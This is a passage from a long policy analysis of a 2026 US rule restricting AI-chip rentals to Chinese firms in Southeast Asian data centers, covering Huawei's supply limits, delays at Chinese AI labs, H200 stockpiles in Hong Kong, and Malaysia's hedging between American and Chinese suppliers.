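- Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year only in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM. This excludes chips with slower memory, which could add several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the same number as in McGuire's higher scenario, which he considered very aggressive. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between his scenarios of 1 million and 2 million. So analysts have underestimated Huawei before. But in both years Huawei had a stockpile of foreign memory that it won't have in 2027.

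Better chips will not remove the memory limit. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than it had planned. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the chip will have 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 950DT version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. Huawei says each generation doubles the computing power of the last. Each gigabyte of scarce HBM will therefore support about a third less computing power in the 960DT than in that 950DT.

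Investors expect the rule to increase demand for Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported that shares in Huawei's suppliers and in Chinese memory and equipment companies had surged by December 1. Higher share prices make new factories easier to finance, but Huawei can't meet extra demand while it is already selling all the chips it makes.

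### What Huawei has exported

Huawei has offered its chips to many foreign buyers, but there is little evidence that it has delivered any in large numbers. In July 2025, it was offering the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of the 910B, an older and weaker chip, and had closed no deals. It was keeping the 910C for Chinese customers. A private project in Malaysia was to use about 3,000 Ascend chips, but the government distanced itself from the project. Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country.

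By September 2026, Malaysia was considering Huawei's 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), but had signed nothing (Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Huawei was also competing to build a data center for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival bid (Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). If Malaysia goes ahead, it will be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

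Huawei could probably supply the Malaysian project. At $20,000 per chip, the entire budget would buy about 25,000 chips, less than 2 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, and the real number would be smaller because the budget must also cover servers and buildings. But the 910C is sold out and depends on the last of the foreign memory, so every chip sent to Kuala Lumpur would be taken from Chinese customers who wanted it.

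Southeast Asian data centers may struggle to get enough Huawei chips. Huawei is limiting shipments abroad because it can't meet demand in China, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), which cites Reuters. The US Commerce Department also warned in 2025 that buyers could face penalties for using the 910B, 910C or 910D without approval, because Huawei makes them with American technology.

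Some Trump officials worry about even small Huawei exports because they think the company could win customers with a few thousand chips now and sell them many more later. Their colleagues conclude that if Huawei can offer only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones, Washington has time to insist on strict conditions for American hardware.

### Chinese clouds and computing sold across the border

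Customers in a Southeast Asian hub can use Chinese computing power without buying Huawei chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all run cloud data centers in the region and rent out computing power as Amazon and Microsoft do. Most of this capacity appears to be for ordinary work such as storage and websites. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and operated a data center with a large cluster of AI chips outside China.

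The 2023 headquarters test helps explain why, and the November 2026 rule now also covers large rentals. A Chinese cloud company that wants a large AI cluster in the region without American permission must therefore bring in Chinese chips, which come from the same limited supply as Huawei's exports.

In June 2026, the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America confirmed that it was still studying whether to use the newest Ascend chips in its services there, but gave no date. He described the Ascend 950 as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China itself (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

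The other possibility is to leave the chips in China and sell their computing power abroad. Huawei tried this in 2025, when it offered foreign customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China because it did not want to export the 910C chips inside. ByteDance does the reverse when it uses chips in Johor remotely from China.

Runjian, a company in Guangxi, the Chinese region that borders Vietnam, is trying a simpler version. It runs AI models in the city of Nanning and charges foreign customers by the token. In July 2026 it signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners, including Malaysia's National Aerospace and Defence Industries, according to *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026), an article from the state-run China Economic Net. Customers' requests reach Nanning over a dedicated cross-border line, and only the results go back. The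 article gives no figures for sales or the number of chips.

This kind of service suits China better than exporting chips, because its chip shortage is less severe for inference than for frontier training. Customers also don't need their own data center or a US license for imported hardware.

But many customers will not want to send their data to China, and some countries' laws may forbid it. Runjian says it can install systems on a customer's premises, but that would mean exporting hardware again. It says it is also working on encryption that would let it process requests it can't read, but this is not finished. Tokens from Nanning also wouldn't help a Malaysian operator that loses ByteDance as a customer, because they would compete with any AI services it tried to sell from its empty racks.

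## Whether losing the region would slow Chinese AI

The case for the November 2026 rule rests on five claims: Chinese labs are short of computing power; chips rented in the hubs relieve the shortage; the rule takes those chips away; the substitutes are slower, scarcer or more expensive; and the labs therefore release their best models later. Each claim depends on the one before it, so if any of them is weak, the rule would have little effect on Chinese AI.

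The first two claims have good support. It is too early to judge the third, because operators have until February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses for their existing Chinese customers. The fourth depends largely on Beijing, which has kept about 600,000 American chips waiting in Hong Kong.

### How short the labs are, and what they rent

Prices are the clearest sign of a shortage. By late October 2026, a quote in mainland China for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips was about three times as high as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Quotes can differ from sale prices, but a university procurement record from October 21 lists two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $60,000. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

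China is short of high-end chips rather than space to house them. Its computing facilities had filled only 71.4 percent of their rack space on average, according to government figures that Wallstreetcn reproduced in August.

In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, May 2026), Tan concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Neither source gives the share of training done abroad.

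Tan also noted that INF Tech's rental in Indonesia was orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model. That is a fair point about the smaller renters, but not about ByteDance.

### What the labs expect to lose

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of in January. Yam News' *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026), which summarizes the same reporting, adds that Moonshot looks for overseas suppliers first and that computing power inside China could not fill the gap.

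A rough calculation shows what this forecast implies. Suppose each new model takes a fixed amount of computing, and the lab starts on the next model when it finishes the last. If the lab loses a share *s* of its computing power, the interval between models grows from *T* to:

T / (1 − s)

The interval doubles only if *s* is one half. Moonshot therefore seems to expect to lose at least half of its computing power for training, even after finding what substitutes it can. The figure could be higher, because some of the work on a new model, such as collecting data, takes the same time regardless of the number of chips. It could also be lower if K4 needs much more computing than K3 did and Moonshot was counting on renting more.

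The forecast has weaknesses as evidence because it comes from unnamed people, Moonshot did not comment, and it describes a complete loss of overseas access, which has not happened. Anyone at a Chinese lab who wants Beijing to allow more Nvidia chips into China also has a reason to sound pessimistic.

Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it can't explain much of that delay. One source in The Business Times blamed the delay partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, which means training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. The same source expected the rule to push the release back further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation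 crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also names DeepSeek among the labs whose flagship models are stalling.

Distillation will make the rule's effect hard to measure. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million conversations with its Claude models that it suspected were part of distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI among the companies responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have made copying harder, and Moonshot has begun distilling Google and Meta models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A lab that can't learn from a stronger model needs more computing power to reach the same level, so the chip controls and the defenses against copying reinforce each other. *Beijing's AI ambitions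 are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but it considers both causes together, so a delay in the next Chinese models should be attributed only partly to the rule.

### What the rule has removed so far

By early December, the rule had mainly stopped new business. The clearest case is Moonshot's canceled $150 million deal for computing on Blackwell chips in Indonesia. On one index, renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.19 an hour in the latest reading after October. At that price, $150 million would pay for about 2,400 chips for a year, or 480 for five years. The rule lets an operator provide Chinese customers with only 12 million TPP, or about 200 B300s, without a license, so the deal would have needed one on almost any plausible terms. The money would have bought Moonshot about 21 million B300-hours for training,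 equal to about 52 million H100-hours, or about 1.7 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices for signs that Chinese customers are leaving. The B300 price fell 7 percent from $7.72 at the end of October. Prices should fall if Chinese demand disappears, but this drop is small and could have other causes.

Clusters that already serve Chinese customers can keep doing so until February 17 unless their operators end the service sooner. That 90-day period is almost 13 weeks, and a cluster the size of Meta's needed ten or eleven weeks to train Llama 3.1. A lab with enough chips in Johor could therefore finish one large training run before the deadline. The loss would affect later models, which is another reason to treat this winter's release dates as weak evidence of its effect.

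### American chips waiting in Hong Kong

The largest possible substitute for the region's data centers is American chips sold directly to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers there. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

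The policy covers the H200 but not Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
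- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users with headquarters in China and certain other countries.

Only exports from the United States qualify for the more lenient review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States on the way to China, and Washington collects a 25 percent tariff when they do.

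US officials have approved many of these sales. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS granted the approvals in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total is consistent with what is known about individual licenses. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, each reportedly allowed 75,000 to 100,000 chips, or 750,000 to 1 million in all.

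Few of these chips have reached the mainland. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must approve each purchase. By August it had let ByteDance and Tencent take about 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. It wanted companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By November, about 600,000 were in storage there. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, even though Chinese companies want the chips.

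On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 but was no longer shipping any. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, that revenue represents 80,000 to 96,000 chips, far fewer than BIS had approved. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

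If Nvidia released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and Beijing admitted them, Chinese labs could replace most of the computing power they stand to lose. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory, so these chips equal nearly 90 percent of the roughly 680,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Replacement would take time, because someone would have to power the chips and connect them into large clusters. They would need about 880 megawatts if they used power at the rate the Nusajaya campus did in 2024. They are also a generation older than many of the chips in the hubs. Even so, no other substitute could close so much of the gap in 2027.

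### Other substitutes

Moving to another country helps less than it used to, because the data-center control applies worldwide. Moonshot has been renting more computing power in Europe, according to Yam News, but a European operator that provides it with more than 12 million TPP now needs a license too. Garcia Herrero notes that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland might fall under the rule. However, BIS has fewer opportunities to ask operators outside the five named countries who will use their chips.

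Data centers in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover, are a bigger loophole. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. He thought they had probably preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. A company that has lost its cluster in Johor may decide to accept that risk. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over rentals both in the United States and abroad. The House passed it in January, but the Senate has not.

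Chinese companies can also rent below the limit. To replace 680,000 H100-equivalents this way, they would need about 900 unconnected data centers, each filled almost to the limit, and could not combine them to train one model. A few dozen such rentals could still help run finished models, which might free some chips in China for training, though often not the best ones.

Labs can also try to train good models with less computing. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. A smaller model generally takes less computing to train on the same amount of text. But Z.AI plans to release GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, which suggests it doesn't see the new design as a full replacement for size. American labs can also adopt efficient methods, and they have more chips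 to use them on. Better methods may therefore bring Chinese models out sooner without narrowing the gap with American ones.

The remaining option is Chinese chips, but replacing the region's rented computing power would take more than three-quarters of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, all of which already has buyers. Chinese companies can build very large clusters from domestic parts. In July, the supercomputer maker Sugon opened one with 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to a Wallstreetcn article that doesn't include the performance of each chip. Moonshot also plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips, so switching could take Moonshot months of engineering work even if it finds enough Chinese chips.

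### A range for the delay

The hubs hold perhaps 15 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and possibly as much as 30 percent. If every lab and every kind of work loses the same share of its computing power, the same formula gives the average effect on a lab that releases a model every six months.

| Share of the lost computing power replaced | China's remaining loss, if the region holds 15% | New interval | New interval if the region holds 30% |
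|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 7.1 months | 8.6 months |
| Half | 7.5% | 6.5 months | 7.1 months |
| All | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |

With the 15 percent share, even a complete and permanent loss would delay each model by only about a month. These delays would accumulate, so the fourth model after the cutoff would arrive more than four months late. That would be noticeable but far from crippling, and a much shorter delay than Moonshot expects.

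The average is misleading because the labs don't use all their chips for the same work. Training accounts for 23 percent of the minimum stock of chips that Corvino thinks China needs. Suppose the same share applies to all of China's computing power. Then out of every 100 units, training uses 23 and the region provides 15. If labs use only 3 of the region's 15 units for training, losing them cuts training capacity by 13 percent, and the six-month interval grows to 6.9 months. If they use 10, training capacity falls by 43 percent and the interval grows to 10.6 months, close to the doubling Moonshot forecast. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which case is more realistic.

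Labs could limit the damage by moving chips in China from other work to training. But many of those chips, such as the H20 and Huawei's 950PR, are poorly suited to training, and a company can't turn scattered inference servers into a training cluster just by changing their software. This also makes the bottom row of the table optimistic, since Chinese companies could replace every lost H100-equivalent and still have less capacity for training.

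The loss would also grow with time. If the region's share had reached 21 percent in 2027, as the Institute for Progress figures imply, losing it would lengthen the interval to 7.6 months on average. Much of the rule's effect would come from clusters that operators now won't build for Chinese customers, so a count of the chips in the region today would not include it.

### Would the controls make China self-reliant sooner?

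Tan reports the argument that cloud controls, like earlier export controls, could lead Beijing to speed up its own chipmaking. Moonshot's interest in training on Chinese hardware is a small piece of evidence for this. If several leading labs also train on Chinese hardware, the resulting improvement in Huawei's software could help the company more than the extra sales would.

But Beijing was already pushing hard for self-reliance, and had kept out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Chinese companies wanted to buy months before the rule existed. Huawei also can't make many more chips in 2027 to meet extra demand, because a memory shortage limits its output. The rule could still bring in money for new factories and make labs more willing to tolerate immature software, but both would take years to have much effect. Self-reliance is therefore a real danger in the long run, but a weak reason to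 expect the rule to fail in its first year or two.

The rule could even lead China to import more American chips. Tan observed that remote access to the best chips gave Beijing another reason to feel less dependent on importing them. As long as ByteDance could train in Johor, China's planners could refuse the H200 with little harm to Chinese AI. Without the rentals, they have to choose between promoting Chinese chips and keeping Chinese models competitive, a trade-off that Garcia Herrero also describes. If they admit the H200s, Chinese labs will get back much of their computing power, and Huawei will face more American competition at home. The rule would then have done little to slow Chinese AI, but it would not have made China more self-reliant.

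### Would it be better to keep watching?

Another argument for leaving rentals alone is that Washington could have stopped them at any time. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever the United States can pull only once. If it waits, it can cut off much of China's computing power quickly in a crisis, whereas acting early gets it a modest delay and gives Chinese companies years to find substitutes.

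Rentals can also give the US intelligence. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but they have the technical means to, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. American officials might learn a good deal about a Chinese model from the servers that train it. Tan leaves open how valuable this is.

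Access under the surveillance law is probably more useful when the operator is an American company like Oracle than when it is one like Aolani, which is much harder to reach under American law. Chinese companies also know about the law and can keep their most sensitive work elsewhere.

Another weakness in the argument for waiting is that the labs would already have copied their finished models to China by the time of a crisis. The threat of cutting off American chips also weakens as Chinese chips improve. But if Washington believes one generation of AI will matter far more than the others, it has good reason to save the cutoff for that moment.

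Washington keeps some of this leverage under the rule because it can still offer license approvals in trade talks with Beijing. The current trade truce ends on January 10, 2027, more than a month before the deadline for existing rentals. China has leverage too. When the United States extended some export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and Tan notes that China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing. If BIS grants licenses freely to avoid another dispute, the rule will give American officials more information about Chinese training but won't slow it much.

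### Selling chips while restricting rentals

Both sides call US policy inconsistent. Supporters of cloud controls objected that Washington restricted chip sales to Chinese companies but not rentals. Critics can now reply that it makes no sense to stop ByteDance from renting chips in Malaysia while approving sales to it in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned in February that opening a path for H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict remote access sent mixed signals about US goals.

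Differences between the chips explain part of the inconsistency. BIS is willing to allow sales of the H200 to China, while the largest new rentals in the region involve Blackwell chips, which have about two to two and a half times the computing power. A government could sensibly allow sales of the older chip and withhold the newer one. Tan also argues that blocking rentals would make licenses for somewhat weaker chips more useful in negotiations, because Chinese companies would have fewer alternatives.

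This defense works only if Washington rations the licenses. BIS approved 879,000 chips in six months. If most were H200s, they would provide more computing power than Chinese companies rent in all of Southeast Asia. Some of the approvals went to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H200, so a developer with enough H200s can train a very capable model. For now, the sales don't cancel out the limits on renting, mainly because Beijing won't let most of the chips in and Nvidia has stopped sending them.

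## Whether hub governments turn to Huawei and Chinese clouds

No hub government appears to have bought Huawei's AI chips because of US export controls. Malaysia has come closest, leaning toward Huawei for a national AI project in September 2026. But the reported reasons had little to do with the supply of American chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not announce its November 2026 rule until ten weeks later. Since the announcement, Malaysian ministers have told data centers to comply.

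### How controls might push governments toward China

The argument that controls backfire in this way runs as follows:

1. Controls make American supply uncertain. A buyer that could import chips freely one year needs a license or a share of a quota the next.
2. Many Southeast Asian governments practice hedging, which means keeping ties with two rival powers so as not to depend on either. Uncertain supply gives them a reason to find a second source.
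3. Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American, so in practice the second source is Huawei or a Chinese cloud company.
4. Engineers learn Huawei's tools and write software for its chips, which makes it expensive to return to Nvidia even if Washington later relaxes the controls.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, wanted to spread American AI hardware around the world, with security conditions attached, so that companies building data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East would not turn to Chinese suppliers, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2025). He thought the United States had limited time because Huawei was catching up. Sacks was defending the decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip imports by countries like Malaysia. The November 2026 rule sets no cap, but a Malaysian buyer again needs Washington's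 permission to get an Nvidia chip.

Okun and Viterale (2026), consultants in the region, make a weaker claim in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. They argue that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to belong to both the American and Chinese technology systems and are finding it harder. That may well be true, but companies that have to choose could choose the American system.

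The supply of American chips has been unpredictable. In less than two years, the US government dropped one set of restrictions on Malaysia, shelved another and imposed a third with three days' notice.

The lock-in part of the argument is less convincing, because lock-in currently favors Nvidia. The region's large AI clusters run on Nvidia chips, and their users have written software for those chips. Huawei has a better chance of winning new government systems that have no existing software to move.

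### Hedging in 5G

Malaysia hedged between Chinese and Western technology before US chip controls affected it much. In September 2023, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said a second national 5G network would allow "more effective participation by Huawei" and let the country benefit from different technologies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Malaysia's U Mobile signs MoU's with Huawei and ZTE* (2025). At the time, Malaysian companies could import advanced AI chips without a US license. By April 2025, U Mobile, which won the contract for the second network, had signed memorandums of understanding with Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker.

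Malaysia also kept its first 5G network. On November 25, 2026, nine days after BIS announced its rule, Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil said the government would maintain both networks so that each could replace the other if it failed (Mahpar, 2026, *Govt to maintain dual 5G network policy, says Fahmi*).

The 5G case makes it plausible that Malaysia would buy Huawei's AI chips despite American objections. It also suggests that such a purchase would probably supplement American chips. About 19 months passed between Anwar's remark and U Mobile's memorandums, so the lack of any Huawei order in the first three weeks of the new rule is very little evidence that Malaysia won't place one.

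### What Malaysia did after each change in US policy

Malaysia has not moved toward or away from Huawei in step with US chip controls. If the controls were driving it toward the company, it should have moved closer when Washington tightened them and further away when Washington loosened them.

| Change in US policy | What Malaysia did next |
|---|---|
| January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with import quotas | In March, ministers form a task force to tighten oversight of Nvidia chips |
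| May 2025: Washington drops the quotas and warns against using Huawei's Ascend chips | A deputy minister announces a national Huawei system, and her office retracts the remarks a day later |
| July 2025: news of a draft rule restricting shipments to Malaysia and Thailand | The government requires permits for American AI chips leaving the country |
| May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses | By September, the government is leaning toward Huawei for a national AI project |
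| November 2026: BIS requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia and for large rentals to Chinese companies | Ministers tell data centers to comply and begin a review of re-exports |

Malaysia mostly became more cooperative after Washington tightened controls, and its most public move toward Huawei came within a week of Washington loosening them. But these five episodes don't prove that controls keep Malaysia away from Huawei. Washington was pressing Malaysia in other ways throughout, and some of these decisions must have been in preparation long before the US policy changes they followed.

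### The Huawei project of May 2025

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that Malaysia would be the first country to use Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". TrendForce's *Malaysia Unveils Region's First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei's Ascend* (2025) described a complete national system in which Huawei processors would run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On May 20, Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without explanation.

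The trade ministry then said that the project was a private one between Huawei and a local company, Skyvast Corporation, and was not part of any agreement between governments or national program, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). The ministry promised to respect export control laws and, in the same statement, reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to set its own policies.

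The system would have been small. Free Malaysia Today reported 3,000 servers, but Bloomberg later reported 3,000 chips. If those were Ascend 910Cs, together they would have had the arithmetic power of about 2,400 H100s, less than 0.5% of what DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor has now.

The week before Teo's speech, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls. Because the chips depend on American technology, US law can apply even when a Chinese company sells them to a Malaysian one. The department removed the words "anywhere in the world" during a dispute with Beijing, but US officials still treated the warning as valid. Some saw Malaysia's retreat as evidence that the warning had worked, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

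They may be right, but if the trade ministry's account is accurate, the government had no project to give up. Sacks instead took the announcement as proof that Chinese suppliers had arrived and that Washington was dropping the quotas "just in time". Skyvast and Huawei must have planned the project while the quotas were still pending, so fear of a shortage could have influenced them, but neither Malaysia's ministers nor Huawei gave that as a reason.

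### A permit for chips leaving Malaysia

US pressure on Malaysia in 2025 was mainly about smuggling. In March, then trade minister Zafrul Aziz said the US government had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Fortune (2025) reported that he had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled items under the Strategic Trade Act, the country's export control law, according to The Vibes. In July 2025, the government partly closed this gap by requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of American AI chips. Miller & Chevalier's *Collmann Griffin Comments on Malaysian Data Center Slowdown in Reuters* says that Malaysia did so under US government pressure.

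The permit requirement had almost no effect on Malaysian data centers. MIDF Research, a Malaysian research house quoted by TechNode Global, expected "zero impact" on them because an operator that imports chips and uses them in Malaysia doesn't need a permit. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025), a Reuters analysis, noted that Chinese data centers could still import American chips for use in Malaysia. Malaysian law allowed those imports, but the United States had required licenses for the sales since 2023. Renting from a Malaysian operator, however, remained legal in both countries.

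Malaysia therefore helped Washington fight chip diversion, which brought its data centers little lawful business, but did not restrict rentals, which brought them much more. It was also trying to finish a trade deal with the United States at the time. This selective cooperation is also hedging, although it involved no Chinese chips.

### The national AI project of September 2026

On September 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's 910C chip for its 2 billion ringgit national AI project. The project is meant to keep sensitive data, including military and intelligence material, inside the country. The government had chosen Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecom company, as the main operator after a public tender. Telekom Malaysia already uses Huawei technology in its cloud, but its current AI computing service runs on Nvidia chips.

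The November 2026 rule can't have caused this, because BIS had not announced it yet. The latest US policy change was the May 31 guidance, which concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and did not restrict sales to Telekom Malaysia. Analysts cited in Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* thought the guidance left Malaysia's data-center industry largely insulated for now.

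Malaysian officials may have been preparing for controls, which they had reason to expect after the July 2025 draft rule and the House vote on remote access. But Bloomberg did not report fear of losing access to American chips among their motives.

One of those motives was control over data. In April 2026, before the May guidance, Anwar complained to university students about the US Cloud Act, which lets American courts order US technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* concludes that Malaysia is considering Huawei because of data, not price.

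Concern about the Cloud Act explains the choice of a Malaysian operator better than the choice of a Chinese chip. The act is a problem when an American company holds the data. If Telekom Malaysia ran the system on Nvidia chips in its own building, Nvidia would normally have no data to give a court. Malaysia might distrust American hardware for other reasons, but avoiding the Cloud Act doesn't require buying from Huawei.

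Price could explain more of the decision than TNW suggests. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) pointed to steep discounts from Huawei while a memory shortage was making computing power expensive. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. Huawei had little need to discount a chip that was sold out in China, so if it did, it was probably trying to win its first foreign government customer.

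The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of price, Telekom Malaysia's existing ties with Huawei and a general wish for independence from American law. Malaysia was hedging even though its own purchases faced no new controls, which weakens the claim that controls cause governments to turn to Huawei. American companies could lose some government contracts in Southeast Asia even if Washington imposed no new controls on data centers there.

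Malaysia also dealt with an American company on such projects. In July, its cybersecurity agency and its communications regulator signed a memorandum with IBM (2026) on national AI and quantum technology. The memorandum is not a purchase, but it shows that Malaysia was considering suppliers other than Huawei.

US officials told Malaysia they were worried about Huawei equipment handling intelligence material, including information from foreign governments. Malaysian national security officials were due in Washington in September to discuss this. Anwar's government was also considering a second tender in which Nvidia could compete more directly, after some US officials complained that American companies had not had enough chance to bid. No contract with Huawei had come to light by early December.

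The November 2026 rule could still push Malaysia toward Huawei, most directly through its license requirement. Telekom Malaysia is not an American company, so anyone who ships it Nvidia chips now needs a license from BIS. The Malaysian government started the project to gain more control over its data, but it would have to wait for Washington to approve the hardware.

But buying the 910C wouldn't free Malaysia from US controls either, because of the US warning about Ascend chips. Washington could also promise quick license approval as part of an American bid. The Trump administration is already working on a program to offer developing countries packages of AI hardware, software and applications, possibly with government financing.

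Even if Huawei wins, it will supply only a modest amount of computing power. The budget could buy at most 25,000 chips, which at their rated speed would equal about 20,000 H100s, or 3 percent of what Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. TNW argues that the precedent would be worth more to Huawei than the money. That seems right, provided Huawei can later make enough chips to supply the governments that follow.

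### Responses to the November 2026 rule

On November 12, four days before BIS's announcement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Johari told Reuters that data centers should comply with it. He said that Malaysia remained open to investment and that the rule would give investors "clear direction" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule would treat data-center services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government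 planned to notify all 117 approved data-center projects only after Washington had officially told it what the rule required (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

Johari also said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-center tenants, and he asked for shipping manifests. The next day, his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review. Customs and other agencies would check whether companies had re-exported chips and whether the shipments had complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

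After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on November 23, Malaysia told data centers not to do business with any of the seven. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) says both that the government "asked" operators to do this and that it "ordered" them to, so it is unclear whether an operator that ignored the instruction would break Malaysian law.

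On December 1, Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He told parliament that his officials could not enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. The request is reasonable, since Malaysian regulators lack complete records of Nvidia's local customers. It may also give Malaysia a defense if Washington ever accuses the country of tolerating evasion.

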